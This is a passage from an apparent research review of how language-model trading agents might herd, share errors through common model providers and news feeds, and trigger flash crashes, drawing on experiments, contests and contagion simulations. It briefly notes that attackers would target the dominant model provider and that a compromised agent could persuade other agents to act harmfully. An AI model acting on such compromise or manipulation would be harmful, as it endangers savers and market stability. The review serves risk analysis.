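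For example, suppose a share is worth $50. The speculators buy until it reaches $53, and trend-followers then push it to $57. The speculators sell to them on the way up, and when the trend-followers stop buying, the price falls back to $50. Speculators can also do the reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price from those who panic. According to Goldstein's slides, this raises volatility and causes crash-like reversals.

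Savers' agents could easily act as the trend-followers. The agents in Kohli's simulation expect recent returns to continue, and their risk overlays make them sell after falls. To exploit them, a planning algorithm would need to know only roughly when those overlays act. It would not need to share their model, so adding providers would not remove the danger.

The scheme depends on having few speculators. With hundreds of them, each would gain by selling a little before the rest, and the coordinated reversal would probably fail. The algorithms learned by trading repeatedly in the same simulated market, whereas the participants in a real market keep changing. Dou and colleagues studied learning algorithms, so it is unclear whether language-model agents would find the same strategy.

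### Could a shared model keep agents calm?

A shared model makes agents' mistakes harder to cancel out, but it could also prevent a panic if agents run because they expect others to run. An agent that knew all the others used the same model could reason that they would probably decide as it did. It would then compare only two outcomes, $120 if everyone stays and $100 if everyone leaves, and stay.

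*Ex Machina* does not test the idea, because the prompt did not tell the copies what kind of investors the others were. The copies' disagreement does show that sharing a model is not enough by itself to make them choose alike. A fairer test would tell each copy that the other 29 run on the same model and see whether they all stay. It should also include a few investors who are not copies. If the fund's assets will grow by only 4%, seven departures make staying the worse choice, so a few nervous investors could give the copies reason to leave. At 50% growth, staying becomes the worse choice only if all 29 others leave.

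Agents can also come to expect one another to leave, as the learning algorithms did. Testing agents one by one would not show whether a group will stay or leave. Goldstein (2026) argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that studying each algorithm in isolation is not sufficient, because each learns from an environment made up partly of other algorithms. The fund experiment by Anand and colleagues supports this. When only one investor decided, both the learning algorithm and the language model left only at ratings around or below 0.5, where leaving was the right choice. The unnecessary runs appeared when there were 30 investors.

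## The case that capable agents steady the market

A cascade continues only while sellers outweigh buyers at prices below fundamental value. An agent that estimates value well would buy a share priced below it. If thousands of agents make the same good estimate, they all buy and push the price back towards value. Software also feels no fear when other investors sell.

In the earlier example, ten leveraged funds sell $40 million for each 1% that the price falls, which lowers the price by another 0.4%. Suppose the original 2% fall did not reflect any change in the asset's value, and that agents buy $20 million for each 1% by which the price is below value. Their purchases offset half of the funds' sales, so the loop gain drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and the total fall from 3.3% to 2.5%. With 25 funds, the loop gain drops from 1 to 0.8, and the total fall, which had no limit in the simple sum, is 10%.

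The agents deepen the fall if they treat it as bad news and sell. By the same arithmetic, if each fund sells $20 million for every 1% drop, the total fall is 5% with ten funds, and with 25 funds each round of selling is larger than the last. To steady the market, the agents have to judge value correctly while prices are falling, and they need cash to buy with. Ross and colleagues found that language models improved pricing in their simulated market, but only while the information was accurate.

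### A herding game first played by people

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) of the Federal Reserve System tested whether language models follow a crowd. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, in which 32 finance professionals in London traded a made-up asset.

The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds, and its price starts at 50. Each trader sees the price, all earlier trades, and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. In each of eight periods, traders state what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. The computer then picks one trader and carries out the choice that matches that trader's signal, and a simulated market maker adjusts the price. If others have mostly bought, a trader who would buy regardless of the signal is herding, and one who would sell regardless of the signal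 is a contrarian.

The game has two versions. In the certain version, everybody knows that news has changed the asset's value. The price reflects all earlier signals, and traders always do best by following their own signals. In the uncertain version, there is only a 15% chance of news, and without it the asset's value stays at 50. The market maker therefore treats most trades as random and moves the price very little. Traders who receive a signal know that there is news, so they can learn more from earlier trades than the market maker does, and joining the crowd can be profitable.

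Hansen and Lee gave the instructions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. The table shows the average across the four models.

| Share of decisions | People, certain | Models, certain | People, uncertain | Models, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal, good or bad | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Herded | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
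| Acted as a contrarian | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Would not trade on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |

The models never herded, but the professionals seldom did either, though Hansen and Lee had to use simulation to estimate the human split between herding and contrarian trading. A bigger difference is that people often refused to trade at all.

The models' written explanations suggest that they avoided herding partly because they did not use the information in earlier trades. In one round of the uncertain version, the price was about 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, using only the signal's 70% accuracy. Counting the earlier trades would have given values of 96 and 83, so it should have bought in both cases. About 63% of all the models' explanations left out the earlier trades in this way.

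The same mistake can look like steadying behaviour. In the certain version, one agent with a bad signal bought at 15.52 because it valued the asset at 30. But the price already reflected earlier traders' signals, and given the agent's own bad signal as well, the asset was worth only about 7. Buying after a steep fall is supposed to steady the market, but this purchase pushed the price further from the asset's value.

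Hansen and Lee then told the models when herding was the most profitable choice. In the uncertain version of the game, the models herded in 47% of decisions and earned an average of 15 lire, the game's currency, up from 3.8. Firms would probably tune their agents for profit too, so models instructed this way may be closer to what firms would use.

Hansen and Lee simulated markets of 100 periods in which traders behaved as they had in the experiments. Prices reached fundamental value quickly with the ordinary models, even when half the traders behaved like people. With the profit-guided models, the typical error shrank even faster, but the average error did not reach zero. Three-quarters of these runs ended within 0.13 of the true value, so such a market would look well behaved until one of the rare failures. The worst run ended 99.99 away from the true value because a crowd had formed around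 wrong signals.

The models also made mistakes when the signals had misleading labels. When green meant good news and red meant bad, they followed their signals 98.5% of the time in the uncertain version. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, that share fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models bought on bad news and sold on good. Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards and Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd, while Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, behaved as before. Hansen and Lee suggest that a shock whose meaning differs from past experience could cause similar errors. The models did not herd when told to act like a typical human, moved partly by greed and fear.

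Hansen and Lee review other laboratory results that also favour the models. Henning and colleagues (2025) found that language models price an asset near its fundamental value when they know its expected dividends and the interest rate. Muntoni (2025) found that the models' price expectations produced steadier prices than people's did, but the result depended on the prompt and the randomness setting.

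None of these experiments put the agents under financial pressure. In Hansen and Lee's game, no agent has debts, a loss limit or clients who want their money back. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has tested whether agents defer to others more in a crisis.

### Selling together without copying

Agents that never watch each other can still sell together, as in the opening case. Economists call this common response. Hansen and Lee's game rules out common response because the computer draws each trader's signal separately.

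If all the traders instead got their signal from the same model reading the same report, they would be wrong together 30% of the time, even without herding. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that investors who use AI to interpret news could receive more similar signals.

From February to November 2026, Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for separate daily calls on 24 large US stocks, mostly technology companies. All three said either Buy or Sell on 189 occasions. In calm markets, all three said Buy on 97.0% of these occasions, compared with 95.6% after the Nasdaq-100 index had fallen over roughly the previous month. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.03 independent ones.

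That number probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Zhang left out days when any model's call was Hold. DeepSeek's 746 calls included 205 Sells, but hardly any of those were among the 189 occasions he counted, so at least one of the other models had usually made no Buy or Sell call. Nearly all of the 189 were unanimous Buys, and three Buys on one stock are right or wrong together, so a high error correlation was almost automatic. Wang and Saxena cite a less extreme figure from a prediction market, where ten models tuned to human preferences were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

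An agent that buys all the time does little to help in a falling market, because it spends its cash before the fall comes and its purchases give other investors no information about value. After a fall, 98% of Claude's calls and 88% of Gemini's were Buys, but so were almost all of their calls in calm markets. Their Buys in calm markets were right 48% and 50% of the time, while 53% of all the daily prices in Zhang's record were followed by a rise.

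Even accurate agents can destabilise a price if each ignores the others' orders. Suppose a share worth $50 trades at $46, and each agent places an order large enough to close a tenth of the gap. Ten agents return the price to $50 at once, but twenty-five push it to $56. If they all then sell by the same rule, it drops to $41, and the swings keep growing. Ross and colleagues' simulated market could not produce these swings, because its price responds to the average order, not the total.

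Language models may fail to anticipate that others will reason as they do. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) reports a pilot of the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less popular side win. The most capable models followed the same rule and acted on it together, as if none expected the others to do so. Once there were enough of them, they became the majority and lost. Private randomness reduced the correlation between their choices in two of the three population mixes but did not restore their advantage.

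### Differences between agents in live contests

If agents disagree, some will buy while others sell. The best-known evidence of disagreement comes from Alpha Arena, a contest that the research firm Nof1 ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Six models each received $10,000 to trade futures on six cryptocurrencies without human help. They had the same instructions and, every two or three minutes, received the same updated price data.

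Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 bet on falling prices much more often than the other models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely did. Qwen 3 often took positions several times as large as GPT-5's. Their returns also varied widely. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that Qwen gained 22.3% and GPT-5 lost more than 62%. GPT-5's loss was 59% based on the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

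But the models could have made similar decisions and still earned different profits. If two agents both bet that bitcoin will rise, one with leverage of 2 and the other with 15, a 4% fall costs them 8% and 60% of their money, respectively. Nof1 did not publish the correlations between the models' positions and noted that they changed from run to run. The models also received no news, so the contest could not show whether they would react alike to a headline.

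Nof1 did find one mistake that several models shared. An early version of the prompt listed prices from newest to oldest, with the order labelled, but these models still read them from oldest to newest, which turns a fall into a rise. The error resembles the swapped colours in Hansen and Lee's game, and mixing providers would not have fully protected the market against this mistake.

*Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes a similar contest in live currency markets, run by the University of Hong Kong (HKU) business school. HKU reported results ranging from a gain of almost 10% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek, which had made money in Alpha Arena. Some models made more than 1,000 trades, while Grok made about 200. Jim Moran, who writes about the industry and co-founded a data company, told ThinkAdvisor (2026) that most such public experiments are too short and noisy to support firm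 conclusions.

Randomness within a single model may matter more than the differences between companies. Identical copies of DeepSeek's model had split over whether to leave the fund in *Ex Machina*. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) replayed real trading situations three times each and required the model to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in 90–95%. The study found no measurable difference in the quality of the models' decisions. Such inconsistency would spread out the orders of agents that share a model, though those agents may act more alike after a single alarming headline than on an ordinary trading day.

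### Assigned styles and simulated bubbles

Clients can also make agents differ by giving them different instructions. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated stock market in which language models acted as value investors, market makers, or momentum traders, who buy what has been rising. The agents kept to their roles. Prices sometimes moved towards fundamental value and sometimes formed bubbles. He also warned that prompts could make agents behave alike. Whether a model steadies the market therefore depends partly on how many clients ask it to look for value and how many ask it to follow trends.

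TwinMarket, a 2025 simulation by Yang and colleagues, adds a social network through which agents influence each other, and it too produces bubbles and sharp falls. But its agents are meant to imitate human investors, including their irrational habits. The bubbles are evidence that language models can do this, and little evidence of how software that a broker builds to manage savings would behave.

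Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, tested how well agents' behavior matches the traits they are assigned. They ran 32 agents on each of four models through a year of real prices for five US shares. Every ten trading days, each agent learned how many others were basing their trades on company accounts and how many on price trends, and could switch strategy. Prompts that described a reluctance to change course after losses clearly affected all four models, but prompts that described a tendency to follow the majority clearly affected only Qwen. With 16 such tests, one result that strong could easily be chance. The weak evidence for majority-following fits Hansen and Lee's finding that personas did not make models herd.

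### Evidence from real trading

Some field data on share trading come from investors' use of ChatGPT. Hansen and Lee cite a 2025 study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who used ChatGPT outages to measure its influence and found that investors rely on it enough to affect trading decisions and market outcomes. That finding does not show whether ChatGPT makes investors trade alike. Zhang cites a study in which orders for shares in hard-to-read firms became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. Shared errors could explain this, but so could other changes in the market over the same period. In both studies, investors could still ignore ChatGPT's advice.

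In their review, Ren and colleagues found no study that measures herding by agents in live trading. The closest record comes from Barton and colleagues, who describe 3,505 agents that traded 12 memecoins (tokens with no business behind them) for 21 days in early 2026. The agents all ran on the same Qwen model, and each traded real cryptocurrency from its own user-funded account. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. Over the three weeks, the average overlap between two agents' portfolios rose from 0.30 to 0.47, where 1 means the same set of tokens.

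Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. That threshold is low, since the agents averaged about 100 transactions every ten minutes. Almost 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods with both buying and selling, so the agents were far from unanimous. The trading record is not enough to tell whether the agents were herding or responding separately to the same information. It is also not enough to tell whether agents would correct prices, because a memecoin has no fundamental value to estimate.

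Barton and colleagues' second group of agents traded about 100 kinds of futures from June 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Unlike value investors, these agents tended to open positions after a sharp rise in the past hour. They did so about two and a half times as often as they would have by trading at random times, and earned nothing extra from it. About 78% of their new positions were bets on rising prices, compared with 60% for a sample of ordinary traders.

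The agents also did not cut their leverage in volatile markets, so they avoided the selling that volatility targets cause. Typical leverage was 5 in both the calmest and the most volatile conditions, and it depended mainly on a risk setting that users chose. But the exchange's rules still forced the closure of 0.7% of positions opened in the calmest conditions and 4.3% of those opened in the most volatile. A real market with the same agents would have had to absorb those forced sales just when it was most volatile.

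## Which networks of agents, assets and model providers are fragile

When one investor has to sell, the damage to others depends on who else owns the same assets. Economists draw these holdings as a network, with investors on one side, assets on the other, and a line from each investor to every asset it holds. In this network, a loss can pass between two investors only through an asset they share, or through a chain of such assets and investors.

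### One failure and the next

*Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios* (Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues, 2012) models a random network in which each investor has the same small chance of holding any given asset. The investors are called banks, but the model fits any investor with debts. Each invests the same sum, divided equally among its holdings. In the main version, each holds $20 of risky assets for every $1 of its own capital, so a 5% fall in the value of its portfolio wipes out that capital.

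The simulation starts when one asset loses 35% of its value or one investor fails. An investor with six assets, one of which has lost 35%, is down 5.8% and fails. With eight assets, the investor is down 4.4% and survives. An investor who fails sells everything at once, and each asset's price drops according to the fraction of it sold, by 10% if a tenth is sold. The new prices may cause other investors to fail and sell, and this repeats until a round passes without a failure. Solvent investors never trade, unlike investors who sell after every loss to keep their leverage on target.

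Caccioli and colleagues predict whether the failures spread using a theory that Francis Galton and Henry Watson devised in the 1870s to study how family names die out. The chain of failures ends if each failure causes fewer than one further failure on average, and it may run through the whole network if each causes more than one. This average plays the same role for failures as the loop gain does for price falls. When investors differ, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix again replaces it. Each entry in this matrix is the probability that one investor's failure brings down another.

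Suppose that every investor holds exactly four assets. If four investors hold a particular asset and one of them fails, a quarter of it comes up for sale and its price falls by 23%. The other three each lose 5.8% of their portfolios and fail too. With five holders, the price falls by 19%, the others lose 4.7%, and they all survive. Applying the same rule to randomly chosen holdings gives the average number of further failures that each failure causes:

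| Assets per investor | As many investors as assets | Twice as many investors as assets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.07 | Below 0.01 |

### Why the danger lies in the middle

Networks are fragile when investors hold two to four assets each, because the investors are easy to ruin and well enough connected to ruin others. Investors with a single asset are also easily ruined, but they have no other holding through which to pass the damage on. Investors with six assets could pass it on in many directions, but a fall in any one asset rarely ruins them.

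In simulations by Caccioli and colleagues with 10,000 investors and 10,000 assets, where the number of holdings varied between investors, large cascades again occurred only within a window of diversification. The window starts when the average investor shares an asset with one other investor, which happens at an average of 1/√n holdings, where n is the number of investors per asset. The simulated window is wider than the formula predicts, partly because the formula leaves out cases in which two failures together ruin an investor who would have survived either one alone.

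Near the upper edge of the window, cascades are very rare but ruin almost every investor when they happen. Caccioli and colleagues call such a system "robust yet fragile". A supervisor who saw it absorb a hundred small failures would have learned little about whether it would survive the next one.

Crowding, here meaning more investors per asset, moves the window towards lower diversification. In the table, doubling the number of investors makes the network more fragile when each holds two assets and much safer when each holds four. With four assets, the network is safer because each investor owns a smaller fraction of each asset, so one investor's sale moves the price less.

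That benefit depends on market depth growing with the number of investors, which Ross and colleagues assume for additional agents. If depth does not grow, each sale moves the price as much as before and hurts more holders, so crowding only does harm.

Lower leverage makes networks less fragile. With leverage of 5 instead of 20, the average in either column never exceeds 0.3, and no cascade can take hold. In Caccioli and colleagues' own networks, cascades spread only when leverage was about 12 or higher, whatever the diversification or crowding. An investor without debts cannot fail in this model. On this evidence, savers' agents that trade without borrowed money are safe from cascades of failures, and so are futures agents with the typical leverage of 5 that Barton and colleagues recorded. But the limit of 12 depends on the assumed price impact, and it would be lower in a thinner market.

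### Investors who sell before they fail

Real investors rarely wait until they are ruined to sell. In the published version of the paper, Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues (2014) let investors sell as their losses mount, and found that this can amplify instability. In the review *Understanding Financial Contagion*, Caccioli (2025) explains that the system becomes less stable as investors try more aggressively to return to their target leverage. Each investor is trying to reduce its own risk, but small losses grow into large ones, as they did when Cont and Schaanning tested leverage targeting.

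Selling early also changes the effect of diversification. Forer, Budnick and colleagues (2025), in *Financial instability transition under heterogeneous investments and portfolio diversification*, studied a random network in which every investor trades back to a leverage target each period. They found that the system is most stable at moderate diversification, which is where the threshold model is most dangerous.

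When investors hold few assets, diversifying puts more capital behind each asset, which makes its price harder to move. When they hold many, their portfolios overlap more and shocks spread further. Forer and colleagues attribute the instability at high diversification to this overlap, but borrowing also contributes. Their formula allows a diversified investor higher leverage because its portfolio looks less risky, and higher leverage leads to larger forced sales.

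Whether diversification protects a group of agents therefore depends on their rules for selling. In Kohli's simulation, the agents' loss limits resemble the threshold model, while their volatility targets are closer to the targeting model. A regulator who asked all agents to diversify more could make some groups safer and others more dangerous.

Uneven networks are more fragile in both kinds of model. Forer and colleagues found that instability rises when investors hold a few large positions and many small ones. Banwo, Caccioli and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of heterogeneity on financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios*, found that the system in the threshold model is less robust to the failure of a random investor when a few investors have very many holdings and the rest have only a few.

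### Flash crashes that spread in minutes

These models calculate price impact with a formula and do not represent clock time. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) simulates the trading itself. Its 50 funds hold 50 assets, and each asset has its own order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. The traders in each market follow simple rules based on how real traders behaved in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. For example, market makers pull back when prices move sharply.

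Each run covers about an hour and a half of trading. A forced seller crashes one asset, meaning its price falls 5% within five minutes. If a fund's debt then rises more than 1% relative to its capital, its lender makes a margin call, and the fund sells the same proportion of each holding until its leverage is back where it started.

Paulin and colleagues compared funds with leverage (assets divided by capital) of 4, 3 and 2.5. They divide debt by capital instead, so their figures are lower by one. At leverage of 4, most networks collapsed, and a cascade that ruined more than 5% of the funds nearly always ruined all of them. The crashes spread from asset to asset within minutes, so a regulator would have little time to step in.

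Crowding in this study means that funds prefer assets in which others have already invested heavily. At leverage of 2.5 and 3, crowding made cascades more likely and crashes spread faster. At leverage of 4, it hardly affected how fast crashes spread, and it made a cascade less likely unless each fund held only one asset.

Crowding can help because funds put their largest positions into the same few assets and leave others barely held. The initial crash hits an asset at random, and a crash in a barely held asset often goes no further. The benefit disappeared when Paulin and colleagues made every fund divide its money equally among all the assets. Crowding would also not help against a false report about a popular company. Even crashes in barely held assets often started a cascade.

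Diversification again had opposite effects at different levels of borrowing. At leverage of 2.5, no cascade occurred when funds held at least three-quarters of the assets. At leverage of 3, the danger rose sharply once funds held 5–10% of the assets, then fell as they held more. At leverage of 4, distress spread faster and by more routes when funds held more assets.

In this simulation, a fund with leverage of 4 faces a margin call after its portfolio falls by only 0.25%. The crashes almost stopped spreading when lenders tolerated a rise of slightly more than 3% in the debt ratio, which corresponds to a portfolio loss of about 0.7%. The result is therefore a warning about lenders or automatic rules that react to tiny losses, but weak evidence about funds that can lose more before a margin call.

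### Providers and news feeds as a third layer

Adding model providers to the network captures the link between agents that share a model but no holdings, like those of the bank and insurer funds:

airline shares — agent A — provider P — agent B — hotel shares — agent C

If P's model misreads a report about travel, agent A sells its airline shares and agent B its hotel shares. Agent C runs on another company's model, which reads the report correctly, but C still loses money because it owns hotel shares. If C has borrowed, it may have to sell as well. P in the diagram can also be a news feed.

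This layer is much more tightly connected than the layer of shared holdings. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index equals the chance that two agents picked at random use the same provider, so at the 0.40 estimated from October's chatbot visits, two in five pairs would share one. Even if agents were spread evenly and independently across four providers and three news services, half of all pairs would share a provider, a news service or both.

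If a million agents are spread evenly over ten model providers, each agent shares a provider with 99,999 others. An error in that provider's model reaches all of them in one step, without a chain of failures. The safety that the threshold model finds in sparse networks therefore doesn't apply.

Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, simulated compromises of AI vendors in a network of 60 vendors and 220 banks. The largest vendor serves 194 of the banks, and the median vendor serves 32. Compromising a top-tier vendor caused average losses 8.3 times those from compromising a middle-tier vendor, although Leytes's importance score was only 3.1 times higher for the top tier.

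These numbers only illustrate a mechanism. All the data are synthetic, and Leytes, who works for the software vendor NICE Actimize, wrote the rule that gives important vendors more customers. He also assumes a compromise can spread between vendors that serve the same bank. The vendors provide services such as fraud screening and credit decisions, and none of them trades.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers, add in their theoretical paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that failures need not strike providers at random. If an attack on a model costs the same however many agents use it, but the gain rises with their number, an attacker will choose the dominant provider. Nagaraj and Lee also show that a compromised agent can spread damage by sending messages that persuade other agents to act. Separating the agents' software systems would not stop this, but nobody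 has yet measured how easily trading agents persuade each other.

Financial regulators already have rules for firms that outsource important work, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes these rules as inadequate for functions that all depend on a few cloud and model providers. Ordinary outsourcing rules make each firm responsible for its own supplier, so two firms can both comply and still rely on the same one.

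### A false signal to some agents or all of them

Kohli's simulation tests the provider layer most directly. For five days, he made some of the agents too pessimistic about returns, as if their model had processed the news incorrectly or someone had tampered with its sources. He compared each run with an identical one without the false signal.

| Agents that receive the false signal | Largest fall in the share index |
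|---|---|
| The dominant consumer provider's, 80% of agents | 105 basis points |
| The largest business provider's, 40% of agents | 67 basis points |
| One of ten equal providers', 10% of agents | 19 basis points |
| Every provider's, with consumer market shares | 122 basis points |
| Every provider's, with ten equal providers | 128 basis points |

Spreading agents over ten providers instead of relying on a dominant one cuts the damage by more than four-fifths if the fault lies with a single provider, but makes no difference if every provider receives the false signal. The gap between 122 and 128 is small, and each figure is an average over only four random histories.

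In this simulation, a false signal has the same effect whether it comes from a model or a news feed. A false report on a feed used by 40% of agents should therefore cause about the same fall as a fault at a model provider with the same share. A market with ten providers and one feed is as exposed to false news as a market with one provider. The 10,000 savers in the opening case were in a similar position, since their agents shared both a model and a feed.

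Raising the share of agents hit from 10% to 80% makes the fall in price about five and a half times larger. The square-root rule alone would make it only 2.8 times larger. The agents' ordinary trades probably explain the difference, because a small addition to an existing imbalance moves the price almost in proportion to its size. A provider with a tenth of the market therefore does less harm than the square-root rule would suggest.

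The test may understate how fast a false signal would affect fully autonomous agents. Kohli's agents act on a changed view only after the client talks to them. If each client has a 10% chance of talking to their agent on any given day, 41% do so within five days. If the chance is 25%, 76% do. Agents that reviewed the news continuously would all receive the signal on the first day.

### Which shock threatens which structure

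| Structure | Fragile to | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant model provider | That provider's own error, a bad update or an attack on it | Theory from Nagaraj and Lee, simulation by Kohli |
| A news feed that all agents share | False news, however many providers there are | Simulations by Kohli and by Ross and colleagues |
| Overlapping holdings bought with borrowed money | A fall in prices or the failure of one investor | Theory, simulation and some data on banks |

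Only the claim about holdings has support from real balance sheets. Caccioli's review describes a threshold model that other researchers fitted to US commercial banks' 2007 holdings. The model partly explained which banks failed from 2008 to 2011. *Quantification of systemic risk from overlapping portfolios in the financial system* (Poledna, Martínez-Jaramillo and colleagues, 2020) uses data on Mexican banks to estimate that counting only what banks owe each other understates the total risk by up to 50%. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how losses spread. No comparable data exist on which trading agents use which providers and feeds, or on what they hold.

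Networks that are safe separately may be dangerous together. *Overlapping portfolios, contagion, and financial stability* tested this using data on lending between Austrian banks and a simplified model of the assets those banks held in common. Contagion through lending alone or shared assets alone caused little damage, but when both operated, bankruptcies became much more common and had large effects on the whole system.

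Nobody has run the same test on model providers and borrowed money together. Kohli's agents do not borrow, so his price falls of 19 to 128 basis points leave out any margin calls. His fall of 67 basis points would trigger margin calls at Paulin and colleagues' funds with leverage of 4, whose lenders react to a loss of 0.25%. In the threshold model, an investor with leverage of 20 would lose about 13% of its capital in the same fall and sell nothing. How much forced selling could add to the price fall from a provider's error therefore depends largely on how small a loss makes lenders and risk overlays act.

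## How many agents it takes to crash a simulated market

In Kohli's test of a false signal, the agents changed their holdings only after their clients talked to them, so the selling took days. Wang and Saxena simulated agents that act on their own within minutes, and counted how many it takes to crash a single stock. Their benchmark is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour.

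### The flash crash of 2010

The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program placing the orders was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its earlier level during the crash, so the program's target selling rate rose too.

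In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) traced the same event through the exchange's trading records. Fast traders and market makers bought some of the contracts at first, but such firms avoid holding much for long. In the later published version, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the firms' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. Shortly before the low point, the 16 most active of them sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in the 2010 version that these fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse.

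By 2:45 p.m. the futures had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. The remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes, although the fund still had more than half of its contracts to sell when the recovery began. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in individual stocks and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, many of them for small investors.

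### From three models to 800 traders

Wang and Saxena first measured how language models trade around a crash. They put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in charge of 300 shares and asked each for an order to buy, sell or hold. They tested every combination of nine price moves over the previous five minutes (from a 6% fall to a 6% rise), two positions (new or already losing 3%), three companies (Microsoft, JPMorgan and ExxonMobil) and two news conditions (no news or one alarming, unsourced item about the company). Each model answered each of the 108 situations three times.

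When the news item was present, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold and Luna sold 77% of the time. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares. In a second test with two other kinds of bad news, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of every 27 cases and Luna in at least 20.

Without news, the models reacted differently to prices. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and the position was losing money. After price falls, Gemini bought in up to 67% of cases if the position was new, but sold in up to 33% if it was losing money.

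Luna was more careful with two old hoaxes: a 2013 post by hackers from a news agency's account and a false 2023 report of an explosion. It held in 318 of 324 cases, usually replying that the item needed confirmation. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the 2013 post named the president of the time, and most of its other replies identified the hoax. When the post said only "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently remembered the event instead of judging the claim, which would not help it against a new hoax.

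The simulation covers one hour of trading in one stock, second by second, and the stock's fundamental value stays at $100. Value traders sell when the price is above that value and buy when it is below, at a rate of 80 shares a second for every dollar below. Each share of net selling lowers the price by $0.0004. That impact rises up to fivefold as the market becomes volatile, to imitate the way market depth vanished in 2010.

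Between zero and 800 agents trade in this market, each with 300 shares. Each agent decides once every 240 seconds, about as long as TradingAgents, a popular academic design, took to reach a decision. The agents start at different points in the cycle. At each decision, an agent trades with the probabilities that Wang and Saxena measured for one of the three models in similar situations, and if it sells, it sells everything in one order. The main simulation uses a table of the language models' earlier answers instead of running the models.

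One of three shocks hits the market ten minutes into the hour. The first is a false news item, which reaches 14 in 15 agents because 14 of the 15 academic designs in Wang and Saxena's review read news. The second is a sell program, in which an outside investor sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes. The third is an outside crash, in which the investor sells 220,000 shares over five minutes. Without any agents, the three shocks lower the price by 0.1%, 2.6% and 9.2% respectively.

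The last two numbers follow from the value traders' rule. The sell program offers 200 shares a second, and value traders buy 200 a second once the price is $2.50 too low, so the price settles near there until the selling ends. The outside crash involves selling 733 shares a second, which value traders match only when the price is about $9.20 too low. Wang and Saxena in effect chose the depth of their 2010-style crash, so its match with 2010 isn't evidence that the market is realistic. Their crash is also more severe than the original. Its 9% drop matches how far the Dow was below its opening level at its lowest point that day, but the futures fell 5.1% in the 13 minutes of the crash.

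### When a crash becomes certain

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall to at least 5% below fundamental value, and they ran the simulation 50 times for each setting. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the false news crashed the market in 2% of runs. The rate was 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300 or more. Rates for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these.

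The value traders' rule also explains why the rate climbs so steeply. If 14 in 15 of 200 agents get the news and sell, that puts 56,000 shares on the market in about four minutes, or 233 a second. If those orders were evenly spaced, they would hold the price about $2.90 too low. But the orders are for 300 shares each and arrive at uneven intervals, and each one moves the price further once the market is volatile, so in most runs the price briefly drops by more than $5. Orders from about 343 agents would keep the price $5 too low even if they were evenly spaced.

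The agents need fewer shares than the outside investor to crash the market because they sell faster. Two hundred agents own 60,000 shares. The sell program has twice as many but lowers the price by only 2.6%.

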